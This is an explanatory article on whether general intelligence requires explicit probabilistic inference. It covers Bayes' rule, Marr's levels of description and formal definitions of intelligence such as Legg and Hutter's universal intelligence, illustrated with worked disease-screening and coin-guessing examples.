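# Whether general intelligence requires explicit probabilistic inference, and how intelligence is defined

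## The question and the ideas it rests on

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. Nearly every agent has to act on incomplete information. Probability theory offers a standard for doing this well, in which the agent assigns a probability to each possibility, revises the probabilities by fixed rules when evidence comes in, and uses the results to choose an action. Researchers in AI, cognitive science and philosophy disagree about whether a generally intelligent agent must actually carry out this calculation. It may only need to act as though it had, or it may not need to do even that.

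Suppose two agents work at a screening clinic. Each receives a patient's test result and states how likely the patient is to have the disease. The calculating agent stores figures for how common the disease is and how often the test errs, and works out its answer from them. The list-keeping agent stores only two percentages, one for positive results and one for negative. Whenever a patient's true condition becomes known, it moves the matching percentage a small fraction of the way towards 100% if the patient was ill, and towards 0% if not. After some thousands of patients, the percentages stay around 9.2% and 0.1%, the same figures the calculating agent gives. Both agents are well calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the patients to whom they assign a 9% chance of disease turn out to have it. Does this difference in method bear on how intelligent the agents are?

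*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. Bakshi deliberately leaves the mechanism open, and formal definitions of intelligence as success at achieving goals mostly do the same. An agent that had this capacity without storing any probabilities would therefore count as generally intelligent. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible needs a separate argument, because the definition doesn't rule it out.

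### Three claims

People who argue about probability and intelligence tend to switch between three claims. The explicit-inference claim is that a general intelligence must calculate with probabilities, using separate representations of how likely things are and general rules for combining them. The weaker as-if claim is that it must behave as if it calculated this way, whatever goes on inside it. The sceptical claim is that it need do neither, so a system could be generally intelligent and still act in ways that no consistent set of probabilities would fit.

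*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, states the as-if claim carefully. It argues that once strong and general optimisation has shaped an agent, people will not be able to predict any large violation of the rules of probability in its behaviour. It does not conclude that such an agent runs the full probability calculation, which would take too much computing. A real agent would have to use some less demanding analogue, if it used one at all.

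AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the usual arguments do not show that advanced AI must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard rules for choosing between options by weighing their outcomes by probability. This is weaker than the sceptical claim that a generally intelligent agent could break the axioms, since those arguments could fail even if general intelligence does require obeying them.

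Explicit calculation doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that would eventually choose the correct move but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A program could likewise calculate probabilities correctly but so slowly that nobody watching it would take it for an ideal reasoner.

A discussion on the forum LessWrong shows how people mix these claims in practice. In *rationality for turing machines*, alexflint asked what Cox's theorem, a result that ties rational belief to the rules of probability, implies for algorithms that a machine could run. alexflint later suggested approaching the question by listing every Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with a given number of states and picking the one that performs best on average. Would the winner be Bayesian,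 meaning that it reasons by the rules of probability, and how could anyone tell? One commenter expected to recognise a Bayesian machine from its behaviour. That test could support the as-if claim about the winner, but not the explicit-inference claim. One could also define the Bayesian machine as the best one, but alexflint pointed out that this gives the word a new meaning, and its connection to the old one would still need to be proved. Designers of general artificial intelligence, among them Ben Goertzel, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Loosemore, have debated much the same questions.

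### Credences and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists what the axioms of probability demand of credences when the possibilities are finite in number and exactly one of them is true. No credence may be negative, the credences in all the possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. A set of credences that obeys the axioms has probabilistic coherence. (Whether an agent has good reason to obey them is a separate matter; the best-known arguments, the Dutch books, turn on sets of bets that guarantee a loss.)

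Bayes' rule connects credences before and after evidence. In *What are natural frequencies?* (2011), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer illustrates it with breast cancer screening. In his example, 1% of women in a region have the disease. The test is positive for 90% of the women who have it and 9% of those who do not. The question is how likely a woman who tests positive is to have the disease.

The prior is the credence in a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, here 0.01. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true: 0.9 for "she is ill" and 0.09 for "she is healthy". Likelihoods need not sum to 1, since each supposes a different state of the world. The posterior is the credence in the hypothesis once the evidence has come in. Writing *H* for the hypothesis, *E* for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given", Bayes' rule is

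$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

and for the positive test it gives

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.09 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.009}{0.0981} \approx 0.092.$$

So the chance is 9.2%. It is low because there are so many healthy women that, even with a low rate of false alarms, the false alarms outnumber the true ones. When Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists this question, 60% thought the answer was between 80% and 90%, close to the likelihood, and 19% thought it was 1%, the prior.

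One can get the same number without the formula by dividing credence among the four combinations of health and test result, then eliminating those the evidence rules out.

| Possibility | Credence before the test | Credence after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.0090 | 0.092 |
| Ill, negative | 0.0010 | 0 |
| Healthy, positive | 0.0891 | 0.908 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.9009 | 0 |

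The two negative rows drop to zero. The two positive rows keep their ratio, roughly 1 to 10, and grow by a common factor until they sum to 1. Philosophers call this conditionalization. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, credences ought to change "as if" the agent had followed these steps, although other procedures could have the same effect. So even for ideal reasoners, the norm specifies the final credences but not how to reach them.

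Coherence also does not determine an agent's prior credences. A doctor who believes the disease affects 5% of women, and who uses the same figures for the test, arrives at a posterior of 34.5%. Her credences are as coherent as those of a colleague who starts with a lower prior and arrives at 9.2%. With an odd but coherent prior, an agent can see a hundred ravens, all of them black, and grow *less* confident that the next one will be black, without breaking either the axioms or the rule for updating. A description of an agent as behaving like a probabilistic reasoner is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reasoner's prior.

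### Agents, environments and policies

The as-if claim is about behaviour, so it needs a definition of behaviour that covers more than the few actions someone has observed. Russell and Subramanian provide one. They describe an environment by its possible states, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent perceives. At the clinic, the state includes who is actually ill, and the filter lets through the test results and, later, some of the diagnoses.

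An agent's policy is the complete rule that maps its history of observations to its actions. (Russell and Subramanian call it the agent function.) In symbols it is a mapping

$$f: \mathbf{O}^t \to \mathbf{A}$$

where **O**<sup>t</sup> is the set of possible histories of observation up to time *t* and **A** is the set of available actions. "Complete" matters here, because the policy covers every history that the agent could meet, including those that it never will.

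The policy is abstract, and a program on a machine has to produce it. At each step the program takes the latest observation and the agent's internal state, and returns an action and a new internal state. If the agent stores probabilities, they are part of the internal state, and if it applies Bayes' rule, the rule is part of the program. Neither appears in the policy. Two quite different programs can implement the same policy. For many policies, no program on a given machine could produce the actions in time.

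Russell and Subramanian treat goals in the same way. A utility function scores the events an agent brings about and defines the problem its designer must solve. The agent may represent that function internally, but the definition doesn't require it to. They hold that what counts "in the first instance" is what an agent does, not whether it thinks at all. This starting point leaves open the possibility that only agents with certain internal structures can do certain things.

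### Marr's levels of description

Cognitive scientists have a second vocabulary for the same divide, which comes from the vision researcher David Marr. He argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it in three ways, which he explains using a supermarket cash register (Marr, 1982).

The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on how they are sorted into piles, and buying an item and then returning it should leave the total at zero. Together these conditions define addition, however the numbers are written. The algorithmic level covers how the device does it, including how it represents the inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to turn one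 into the other. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry. The implementation level covers the physical material. A child who adds on paper, carrying digits, may be using the same algorithm as the machine with a different physical implementation.

For a digital computer, Love (2015) describes Marr's three levels as the specification of a program, the program itself and the hardware. The name of the top level, "computational", misleads many newcomers because a description at that level contains no steps of computation. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, meaning three kinds of account of the same system. They are not related as wholes and parts, like a body and its cells.

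In the disease test, the task at the computational level is to turn a test result into the posterior that the prior and the likelihoods determine. At the algorithmic level, there are several ways to do this. One is to multiply percentages, as in the formula. Another is to count cases. Of every 1,000 women, 10 are ill and 9 of those test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 healthy women, so 9 of the 98 positives are ill. A third is to use odds. The odds of illness start at 1 to 99, and a positive result is ten times as probable for an ill woman as for a healthy one, so the odds become 10 to 99. A fourth is to look up the answer in a list. Any of these methods could be carried out in a brain, on a silicon chip or on a sheet of paper.

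The choice of representation matters even when the answer stays the same. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, and he observes that this pushes other information into the background. In decimal notation, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but harder to see whether it is a power of 2. Multiplication is hard with Roman numerals. Gigerenzer found something similar with gynaecologists. After one session in which they learned to turn percentages into counts of women, 87% could work out the right answer.

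Explicit inference is thus a matter for the algorithmic level, and as-if inference for the computational level. Suppose that an agent's behaviour matches that of a probabilistic reasoner. Does this commit us to saying that its program represents probabilities and combines them? Marr himself wrote that the levels are "coupled, but only loosely", which settles little, since everything depends on how loosely. (Whether every general intelligence must match a probabilistic reasoner in the first place is a further question, and the one that the sceptical claim answers with a no.)

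Cognitive scientists face this problem because many of them model perception and thought as optimal statistical inference. Zednik and Jäkel (2014), in *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?*, describe three responses. Bayesian realists expect the mathematics of a successful model to reappear in the mechanism. Ma and colleagues (2006) took this step from the computational level to the algorithmic one when they wrote that near-optimal human performance "implies that neurons both represent probability distributions and combine those distributions" roughly by Bayes' rule. Instrumentalists use the model only to describe and predict behaviour, and Griffiths and colleagues (2010) wrote that such an explanation does not require people to use Bayes' rule explicitly. Zednik and Jäkel prefer a position they call pragmatic, which treats the model as a good source of hypotheses about the mechanism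 but not as evidence for any of them. The same choice arises for machines, because researchers can analyse a neural network's behaviour in Bayesian terms even when the network is not explicitly probabilistic (*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

Researchers can still tell algorithms apart by observing behaviour under the right conditions. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Tomaso Poggio designed an algorithm for stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images. They gave up this first algorithm because experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use it, but they kept their account of what stereo vision has to compute.

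The same kind of test works in the clinic example. If both agents are told that the disease has spread and now affects 5% of women, the calculating agent replaces one stored number and answers 34.5% to the next positive result. The list-keeping agent cannot use this information, so it keeps answering about 9.2% until enough new patients have raised its entry. Strictly speaking, then, the two agents never had the same policy. They gave the same answers in histories where the disease stayed as common as before, and anyone who says that an agent behaves like a probabilistic reasoner has to specify the histories in which it does.

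## Definitions of intelligence as achieving goals

Many definitions of intelligence in AI equate it with success, so, like an agent's policy, they leave out how the agent works out what to do. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found that most describe intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with an environment. This property is related to success at some goal and depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change.

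A few definitions refer to what happens inside the agent. The psychologist J. Peterson called intelligence "a biological mechanism" that combines the effects of many stimuli, which would exclude machines. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". His definition locates intelligence in the agent's computation rather than in its muscles or sensors, but it allows any computation that serves the goal.

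### Goertzel's complex goals

Ben Goertzel, who has designed systems meant to have general intelligence for decades, defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". He had published nearly the same words in 1993, and he measured a thing's complexity by the amount of pattern it contains. Applying the definition requires choosing goals and environments, such as earning good grades at online universities. The definition requires these to be complex but does not restrict the method used to achieve the goals. A student who estimates probabilities and one who has memorised the past papers satisfy it equally well if they get the same grades.

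In 2010 Goertzel proposed a version called "efficient pragmatic general intelligence". It averages an agent's success over a chosen range of goals and environments, and lowers the result the more computation the agent uses.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, argues that no single number can capture intelligence, and treats skill at achieving goals as one of its several aspects. He also thinks that when resources are limited, a high degree of general intelligence relies heavily on "cognitive synergy", in which different learning processes share their intermediate results and help each other out of dead ends. This hypothesis about how real systems succeed doesn't follow from his definition and would need separate evidence.

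### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

The best-known formal definition begins from an informal one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this sentence into an equation. They represent goals by a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that the environment sends to the agent along with each observation. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, and whoever designs the environment sets the particular goal by deciding what earns reward. The agent's intelligence is then

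$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

with these symbols:

- *π* (pi) is the agent. For every history of observations, rewards and actions, it gives the probability of each possible next action. An agent that never acts at random gives one action a probability of 1.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment. For every history, it gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
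- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V* is the expected total reward of agent *π* in environment *μ*, meaning the average total over all the ways their interaction could go.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
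- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.
- *Υ* (upsilon) is the agent's score, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which someone tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the agent's best strategy is to guess one head every round.

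The measure favours agents that do well at a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter place it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward after each pairing of observation and action. Nine times out of ten, the learner takes the action with the best average so far, and otherwise acts at random.

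Legg and Hutter write that their definition places "no limits on the internal workings of the agent". They accept that an enormous table of ready-made answers would therefore count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

### Whose probabilities the formula contains

None of the probabilities in this formula is a credence of the agent's. Those in *μ* describe how the environment behaves; the coins show one head half the time whether or not the agent knows it. Those in *π* describe how often the agent takes each action, not what it believes. The evaluator uses the weights to decide how much each environment counts. An agent that always guesses one head earns the best expected reward available in the fair-coin game, even though it has no beliefs about coins.

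The weights are connected with belief, though, because Legg and Hutter treat each one as the prior probability of an environment. They justify these priors by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They also describe the agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's theoretical AIXI. It calculates the probability of being in each environment, given its history and these priors, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. This sounds like the claim that general intelligence requires explicit probabilistic inference.

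It is only the as-if claim, and a short derivation shows why. Call the weight of an environment *w*<sub>μ</sub>, and let *μ*(*h*) be the probability that the environment would produce the observations and rewards in a history *h*, given the agent's actions. What environment *μ* adds to the score from that point on is *w*<sub>μ</sub>*μ*(*h*) times the reward the agent can expect afterwards. After *h*, the best policy therefore chooses the action that makes the sum of these products largest. Dividing every product by the same total leaves the choice unchanged, and turns the factor in front of each expected reward into

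$$\frac{w_\mu\,\mu(h)}{\sum_{\nu \in E} w_\nu\,\nu(h)}$$

which is Bayes' rule with the evaluator's weight in place of the prior. The highest-scoring policy is thus the policy of a probabilistic reasoner who happens to share the evaluator's weights. The derivation fixes what such an agent does and leaves its program open.

Suppose an evaluator counts only two environments, the game with fair coins (weight 1/2) and the same game with double-headed coins (weight 1/16). A probabilistic reasoner with these weights guesses one head in the first round. If two heads come up, its credence in fair coins falls to 2/3 and its credence in double-headed coins rises to 1/3. Guessing one head would now succeed with probability 1/3 and guessing two heads with probability 1/2, so it switches to two. Once a tail comes up, it guesses one head in every later round. Another agent follows a rule that requires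 no calculation. It guesses one head in the first round, then two heads for as long as every coin has landed heads, and otherwise one head. The two agents have the same policy, so they get the same score.

No program can run the highest-scoring policy under the full measure, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so every agent that anyone could build scores below the maximum. The derivation doesn't cover such agents, so it doesn't show how closely their behaviour would resemble a probabilistic reasoner's.

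The weights are also partly subjective, because they depend on the choice of reference machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves that an evaluator can choose a machine on which any one environment dominates. His machine produces the favoured environment from the one-digit program "1". Ordinary programs run on it only if they begin with a long string of extra zeros, which makes every other environment count as more complex. The favoured environment then has a weight of 1/2, and with ten extra zeros all the others together weigh less than 0.001. If the evaluator favours chess, Deep Blue ranks near the top. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change with the machine, but expect little effect among highly capable agents if the machine is simple.

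Weighting environments equally would not solve the problem. Hibbard also proves that every agent gets the same score across a finite collection of environments that never return to the same state, if all environments of the same size have equal weight. In such a collection, the past carries no information about the future. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments with regularities an agent can learn, and the evaluator has to decide which regularities those are.

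### Counting resources

Legg and Hutter's measure gives two programs with the same policy the same score, even if one takes a second to choose each action and the other takes a century. Many people find this odd. By contrast, the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, required behaviour suited to the system's ends "within some limits of speed and complexity".

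The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, adopted a definition of this kind. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*, by Luke Muehlhauser, uses the term "optimization power" for Legg and Hutter's idea, meaning an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences. Muehlhauser likes the idea because it ties intelligence to externally measurable performance, whether consciousness, brute calculation or something else produces it. But if two agents have equal power, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be acting more intelligently. He therefore divides optimization power by resources used, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had called "efficient cross-domain optimization". He admits that this is still imprecise, but points out that engineers made good progress on self-driving cars without an exact definition of one.

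Dividing by resources can reverse a ranking. For example, an evaluator might test the two agents from the clinic in two environments, rewarding accurate answers. The calculating agent applies Bayes' rule, and the list-keeping agent adjusts two stored percentages. In the steady clinic, the disease stays as common as before. In the changing clinic, it suddenly becomes more common, and someone announces the new figure. The evaluator's programs for these environments are 1 and 2 bits long (real ones would be much longer), so the environments' weights are 1/2 and 1/4.

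| | Calculating agent | List-keeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, steady clinic (weight 1/2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward, changing clinic (weight 1/4) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted score | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Operations per patient | 20 | 4 |
| Weighted score per operation | 0.030 | 0.125 |

On Legg and Hutter's measure, the calculating agent scores 0.60 and the list-keeping agent scores 0.50, because the calculating agent can use the announcement. If the evaluator divides each score by the number of operations the agent performs, the list-keeping agent's score is about four times as high as the calculating agent's. The rewards and weights are the same in both comparisons, so the ranking reverses only because the calculating agent performs more operations.

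Resource limits indirectly make an agent's internal procedure matter to the definition, but only through the resources that procedure uses. A third agent might keep two lists, one for each figure, and switch between them when it hears the announcement. If it earns the same rewards as the calculating agent while using 4 operations per patient, it scores 0.150 and beats both of the others. Explicit inference could have the advantage in other environments. When announcements can give any of a thousand figures, one formula may well take fewer resources to store and use than a thousand lists.

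Legg and Hutter reject including resource limits in a definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they see no need for the definition to mention them. If someone found a vastly more powerful way of computing, they think it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

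The rat is a good argument against division. So is an agent that gives every patient the same answer. If it earns an expected reward of 0.3 in each clinic for a single operation, it scores 0.225 per operation, more than any of the cleverer agents. But one can count resources without dividing by them, by fixing a budget and asking which agent does best within it. With 10 operations per patient, the calculating agent can't finish and the list-keeping agent wins. With 30, the calculating agent wins. (Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run in a given class of environments, works along these lines.)

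The objection that including limits in the definition is superfluous is weaker. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and the environment take turns, and the agent can take as long as it needs. It could spend longer than the age of the universe on each move without losing any reward. Real environments change while an agent is deciding, so either the definition or the environments have to include the limits.

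### Adaptation and learning

Pei Wang, who designed a reasoning system for general intelligence, goes further and makes scarcity central to his definition. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it faces. Such a system has roughly constant speed and memory. New tasks can arrive at any moment, each with some time pressure, and may contain anything, including information that contradicts the system's beliefs. "Insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited" because an agent with limited resources could decline tasks beyond its means, which Wang's conditions don't allow.

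By adaptation, Wang means that a system uses its own past experience to prepare for the future. The system is still adaptive if the future differs from the past and its adjustments fail or do harm. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, define intelligence by success, but they allow for luck. In their example, a stranger repeatedly offers someone a $10 note, hands it over at each "yes", and shoots the person at the thirteenth "yes". An exceptionally dim person who says "no" to the thirteenth offer survives by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that success on one occasion is a poor test of intelligence, so they average success over environments.

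Unlike the definitions so far, Wang's restricts what happens inside the agent. He describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability". If two machines solve the same problems, but one learned to solve them and the other came with the solutions fixed, only the first shows intelligence. At the clinic, the list-keeping agent adapts after every diagnosis, while the calculating agent applies the same figures until someone supplies new ones. Neither would satisfy Wang, since neither can take on a new kind of task. His definition doesn't require probabilities. The beliefs in his system, NARS, carry measures of evidence that don't obey the axioms of probability, and he holds that a system short of time and knowledge can't guarantee that its beliefs are consistent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, accepts much of his account but suggests that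 success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call animals or human experts intelligent.

The AI researcher François Chollet also puts learning first. According to Bakshi's summary of Chollet's 2019 proposal, general intelligence is best measured by how efficiently an agent acquires skills, meaning how little experience it needs to become competent at something new. Chollet also takes into account what the agent knew from the start and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met. High skill therefore doesn't prove intelligence, since a designer can build skill in or produce it through enormous amounts of practice.

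Chollet mainly counts experience as the resource, which changes the comparison at the clinic again. After the announcement, the calculating agent needs no new patients to answer correctly, while the list-keeping agent needs a great many. The calculator therefore does better per patient, although the list-keeper did better per operation. However, part of the calculator's advantage comes from its designer, who gave it the test's error rates and Bayes' rule, and Chollet's measure discounts such built-in knowledge. Like the definitions that count computing, this measure allows an agent to use any procedure. Explicit inference would gain from it only if it lets agents learn from less experience.

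### Where the agent ends

All these definitions assume a boundary between the agent and its environment. That boundary is hard to draw for current AI systems because a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, usually runs inside a harness. The harness is software that passes observations to the model, manages which parts of its history it can access, and carries out its actions.

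Suppose a language model takes the same test of skill acquisition twice, with a different harness each time. The first harness shows the model only its last few moves, and the model solves 60% of the tasks. The second also provides a summary of everything the model has tried, which raises its score to 95%.

How to interpret the two numbers as measures of intelligence depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, then the harness belongs to the environment, and the model does better in one environment than in the other. If the agent is the model together with its harness, there are two agents, and one is more capable. Legg and Hutter's formula works either way, but someone has to choose the agent, *π*, before calculating anything. That choice also determines whether the resources used to run the harness count as the agent's.

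Whether an agent performs explicit inference also depends on which parts of a system count as the agent. A system might keep its probabilities in a file of notes and combine them with a separate program, while a neural network only decides when to use them. If the agent is the whole system, it performs explicit inference, but if it is only the network, it merely uses a tool, as a doctor uses a calculator. Anyone who holds that a general intelligence must calculate with probabilities therefore has to specify what the agent includes.

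### Recent definitions of general intelligence

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that some existing AI systems already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their view that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour and conversation, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

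Chen and colleagues apply this even to terms that seem to describe inner structure. In response to critics who say that language models lack a world model, they argue that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. They also don't require an agent to have goals of its own, because they would consider an oracle that answers every question correctly intelligent even if it never initiated anything. They disagree with Chollet about learning, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess skill, but whether it is true of intelligence is in dispute, because Chollet proposes that skill and intelligence are distinct.

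Philosophers commenting on Daily Nous raised objections. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition measures intelligence against human abilities, while the commentary dismisses the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin rejected the whole approach, arguing that how a system produces its answers is legitimate evidence about whether it is intelligent.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To try to make this comparison exact, they score a system in ten areas of ability, taken from a leading psychological theory of how human abilities group together. The areas have names like reasoning, working memory and speed, which suggest parts of a mind, but the scores measure test performance. A system could therefore do well on a test of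 reasoning under uncertainty by any method that gave the right answers in time.

Bakshi asks what properties any system would need in order to fit a definition of this type. He proposes 23 candidates, including symbol grounding, a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. A property stays on his list only if a system without it would fail in some substantial class of tasks. It must also have support from at least two independent fields of research, and it must not be merely a quirk of humans, who are the only clear example of general intelligence available for study. Supporters of the explicit-inference claim could use this approach as a model, since they too need to name a class of tasks at which every agent without explicit inference would fail. Bakshi's own definition makes such a class harder to find. It assumes that the agent has enough time and information,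 which is almost the opposite of what Wang's definition assumes, and an agent with plenty of time can still succeed with inefficient methods.

### Who decides what counts as a goal

Most of these definitions rely on goals, and Richard Loosemore, another designer of general AI systems, thinks this makes them worthless. His example is Goertzel's goal of getting good grades. He argues that nobody can define objectively what counts as this, and that it would take an entire intelligence to interpret the phrase. If a goal is whatever an intelligent system would classify as one, then defining intelligence in terms of goals is circular.

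The AI researcher Richard Sutton starts from McCarthy's definition and asks how we can tell whether something is trying to achieve a goal. According to Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, his answer, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer. A system seeks a goal when it is more useful for the observer to think about its outcomes than its mechanism. For example, someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts, and both views are correct.

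Sutton grants Loosemore that goals depend on an observer, but this doesn't make them arbitrary. To check whether it helps to treat the thermostat as aiming at 20 degrees, people can open a window and see whether the heating comes on. Treating a stone the same way would not help. Legg and Hutter make a similar concession when they write that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment. In their formula, someone decides beforehand which events earn reward, and the agent's score is then calculated from those rewards.

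The charge that these definitions are circular fails because people can tell whether an agent has reached its goal without first judging how intelligent it is. A teacher needs intelligence to mark an essay, but can mark it without knowing anything about the student, and a student who gets good marks in every subject has achieved something that doesn't depend on the teacher's opinion of students. Loosemore is right that such definitions can't explain intelligence to someone who has no notion of it, but people who agree on the goals can still use them to rank agents.

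## Explicit, implicit and as-if probabilistic inference

Most definitions of intelligence as achieving goals don't specify how the agent must achieve them. Whether they still require an intelligent agent to use probabilistic inference depends on what counts as inference, and people use the word in three ways.

As-if inference concerns only an agent's behaviour, while explicit inference requires the agent to combine separately represented probabilities by general rules. Implicit inference lies between the two. The agent's internal states carry the information in a posterior, but the agent has no general procedure for calculating with stored probabilities.

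A machine that predicts the tosses of a bent coin can perform implicit inference using only counting, addition and division. After seven heads and three tails, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. A reasoner who started out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely would get the same figure from Bayes' rule, and the two counts are enough to reconstruct that reasoner's whole posterior.

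### Four machines at the clinic

Four machines can all answer the disease-test question correctly, with 9.2% after a positive result and 0.1% after a negative one.

The formula program works like the calculating agent. It applies Bayes' rule to three stored percentages: the 1% prevalence, the 90% rate of positive tests among ill women, and the 9% rate among healthy women.

The lookup table works like the list-keeping agent. It stores the two finished answers, and each diagnosis moves the matching answer a hundredth of the way to 100% or 0%.

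The network is the smallest neural network possible, a single artificial neuron. It stores a bias *b* and a weight *w*, and it calculates the chance of illness as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + wx)}}$$

where *x* is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. Training on the clinic's past cases has adjusted the two numbers to *b* = −6.803 and *w* = 4.511, which give 9.2% and 0.1%.

The sampler simulates patients and counts them. For each one, it draws a ball from an urn that holds 1 red ball and 99 white ones, and a red ball means the patient is ill. It then draws the test result from one of two other urns, one for ill patients and one for healthy patients. The sampler discards every simulated patient whose result differs from the real patient's and reports what share of the rest are ill. Out of 100,000 simulated patients, about 9,810 test positive, and about 900 of those are ill. The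 reported share typically varies by 0.3 of a percentage point between runs.

Now the clinic announces that the disease has spread to 10% of women. The test is the same as before, so the right answer after a positive result becomes 0.09/(0.09 + 0.081), or 52.6%.

| Machine | Next answer to a positive result | What it takes to reach 52.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Formula program | 52.6% | Changing one stored number |
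| Lookup table | 9.2% | Hundreds of new diagnoses, or new entries from outside |
| Network | 9.2% | Retraining, or adding 2.398 to the bias |
| Sampler | About 52.6% | Swapping nine white balls for red ones |

The formula program and the sampler adapt at once because each can take the new figure as an input. The lookup table can't, so it has to learn from patients who test positive and whose diagnoses are known. With a step of a hundredth, it needs about 280 of them before its entry climbs to 50%. Since 17% of patients now test positive, the clinic must see about 1,600 people to get that many.

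The network is a more interesting failure. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and this shows what training has put into the bias:

$$b = \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} + \ln\frac{0.10}{0.91} = -4.595 - 2.208 = -6.803$$

The first term is the log odds of the prevalence, and the second measures how strongly a negative result counts against illness. Raising the prevalence to 10% changes the first term to −2.197 and does not affect the second. An engineer who knows this can add 2.398 to the bias, and the network will then answer correctly for both positive and negative results. But the network stores only the sum and has no procedure for separating the two terms. If the clinic bought a better test instead, the engineer would have to change both the weight and the bias.

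The severity of each kind of error can also be kept separate from the rest. Suppose each machine must also decide whether to send a patient for a biopsy, and that missing an ill patient is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The biopsy is then worthwhile whenever the chance of illness is above 1/21, or 4.8%, so at the original prevalence every patient with a positive result should have one. If biopsies turn out to be riskier and the ratio drops to 5, the threshold rises to 16.7% and those patients should not have one. All four machines, including the lookup table, can handle this change because they report a percentage that someone can compare with any threshold, whereas a table that stored only "biopsy" or "no biopsy" could not handle it.

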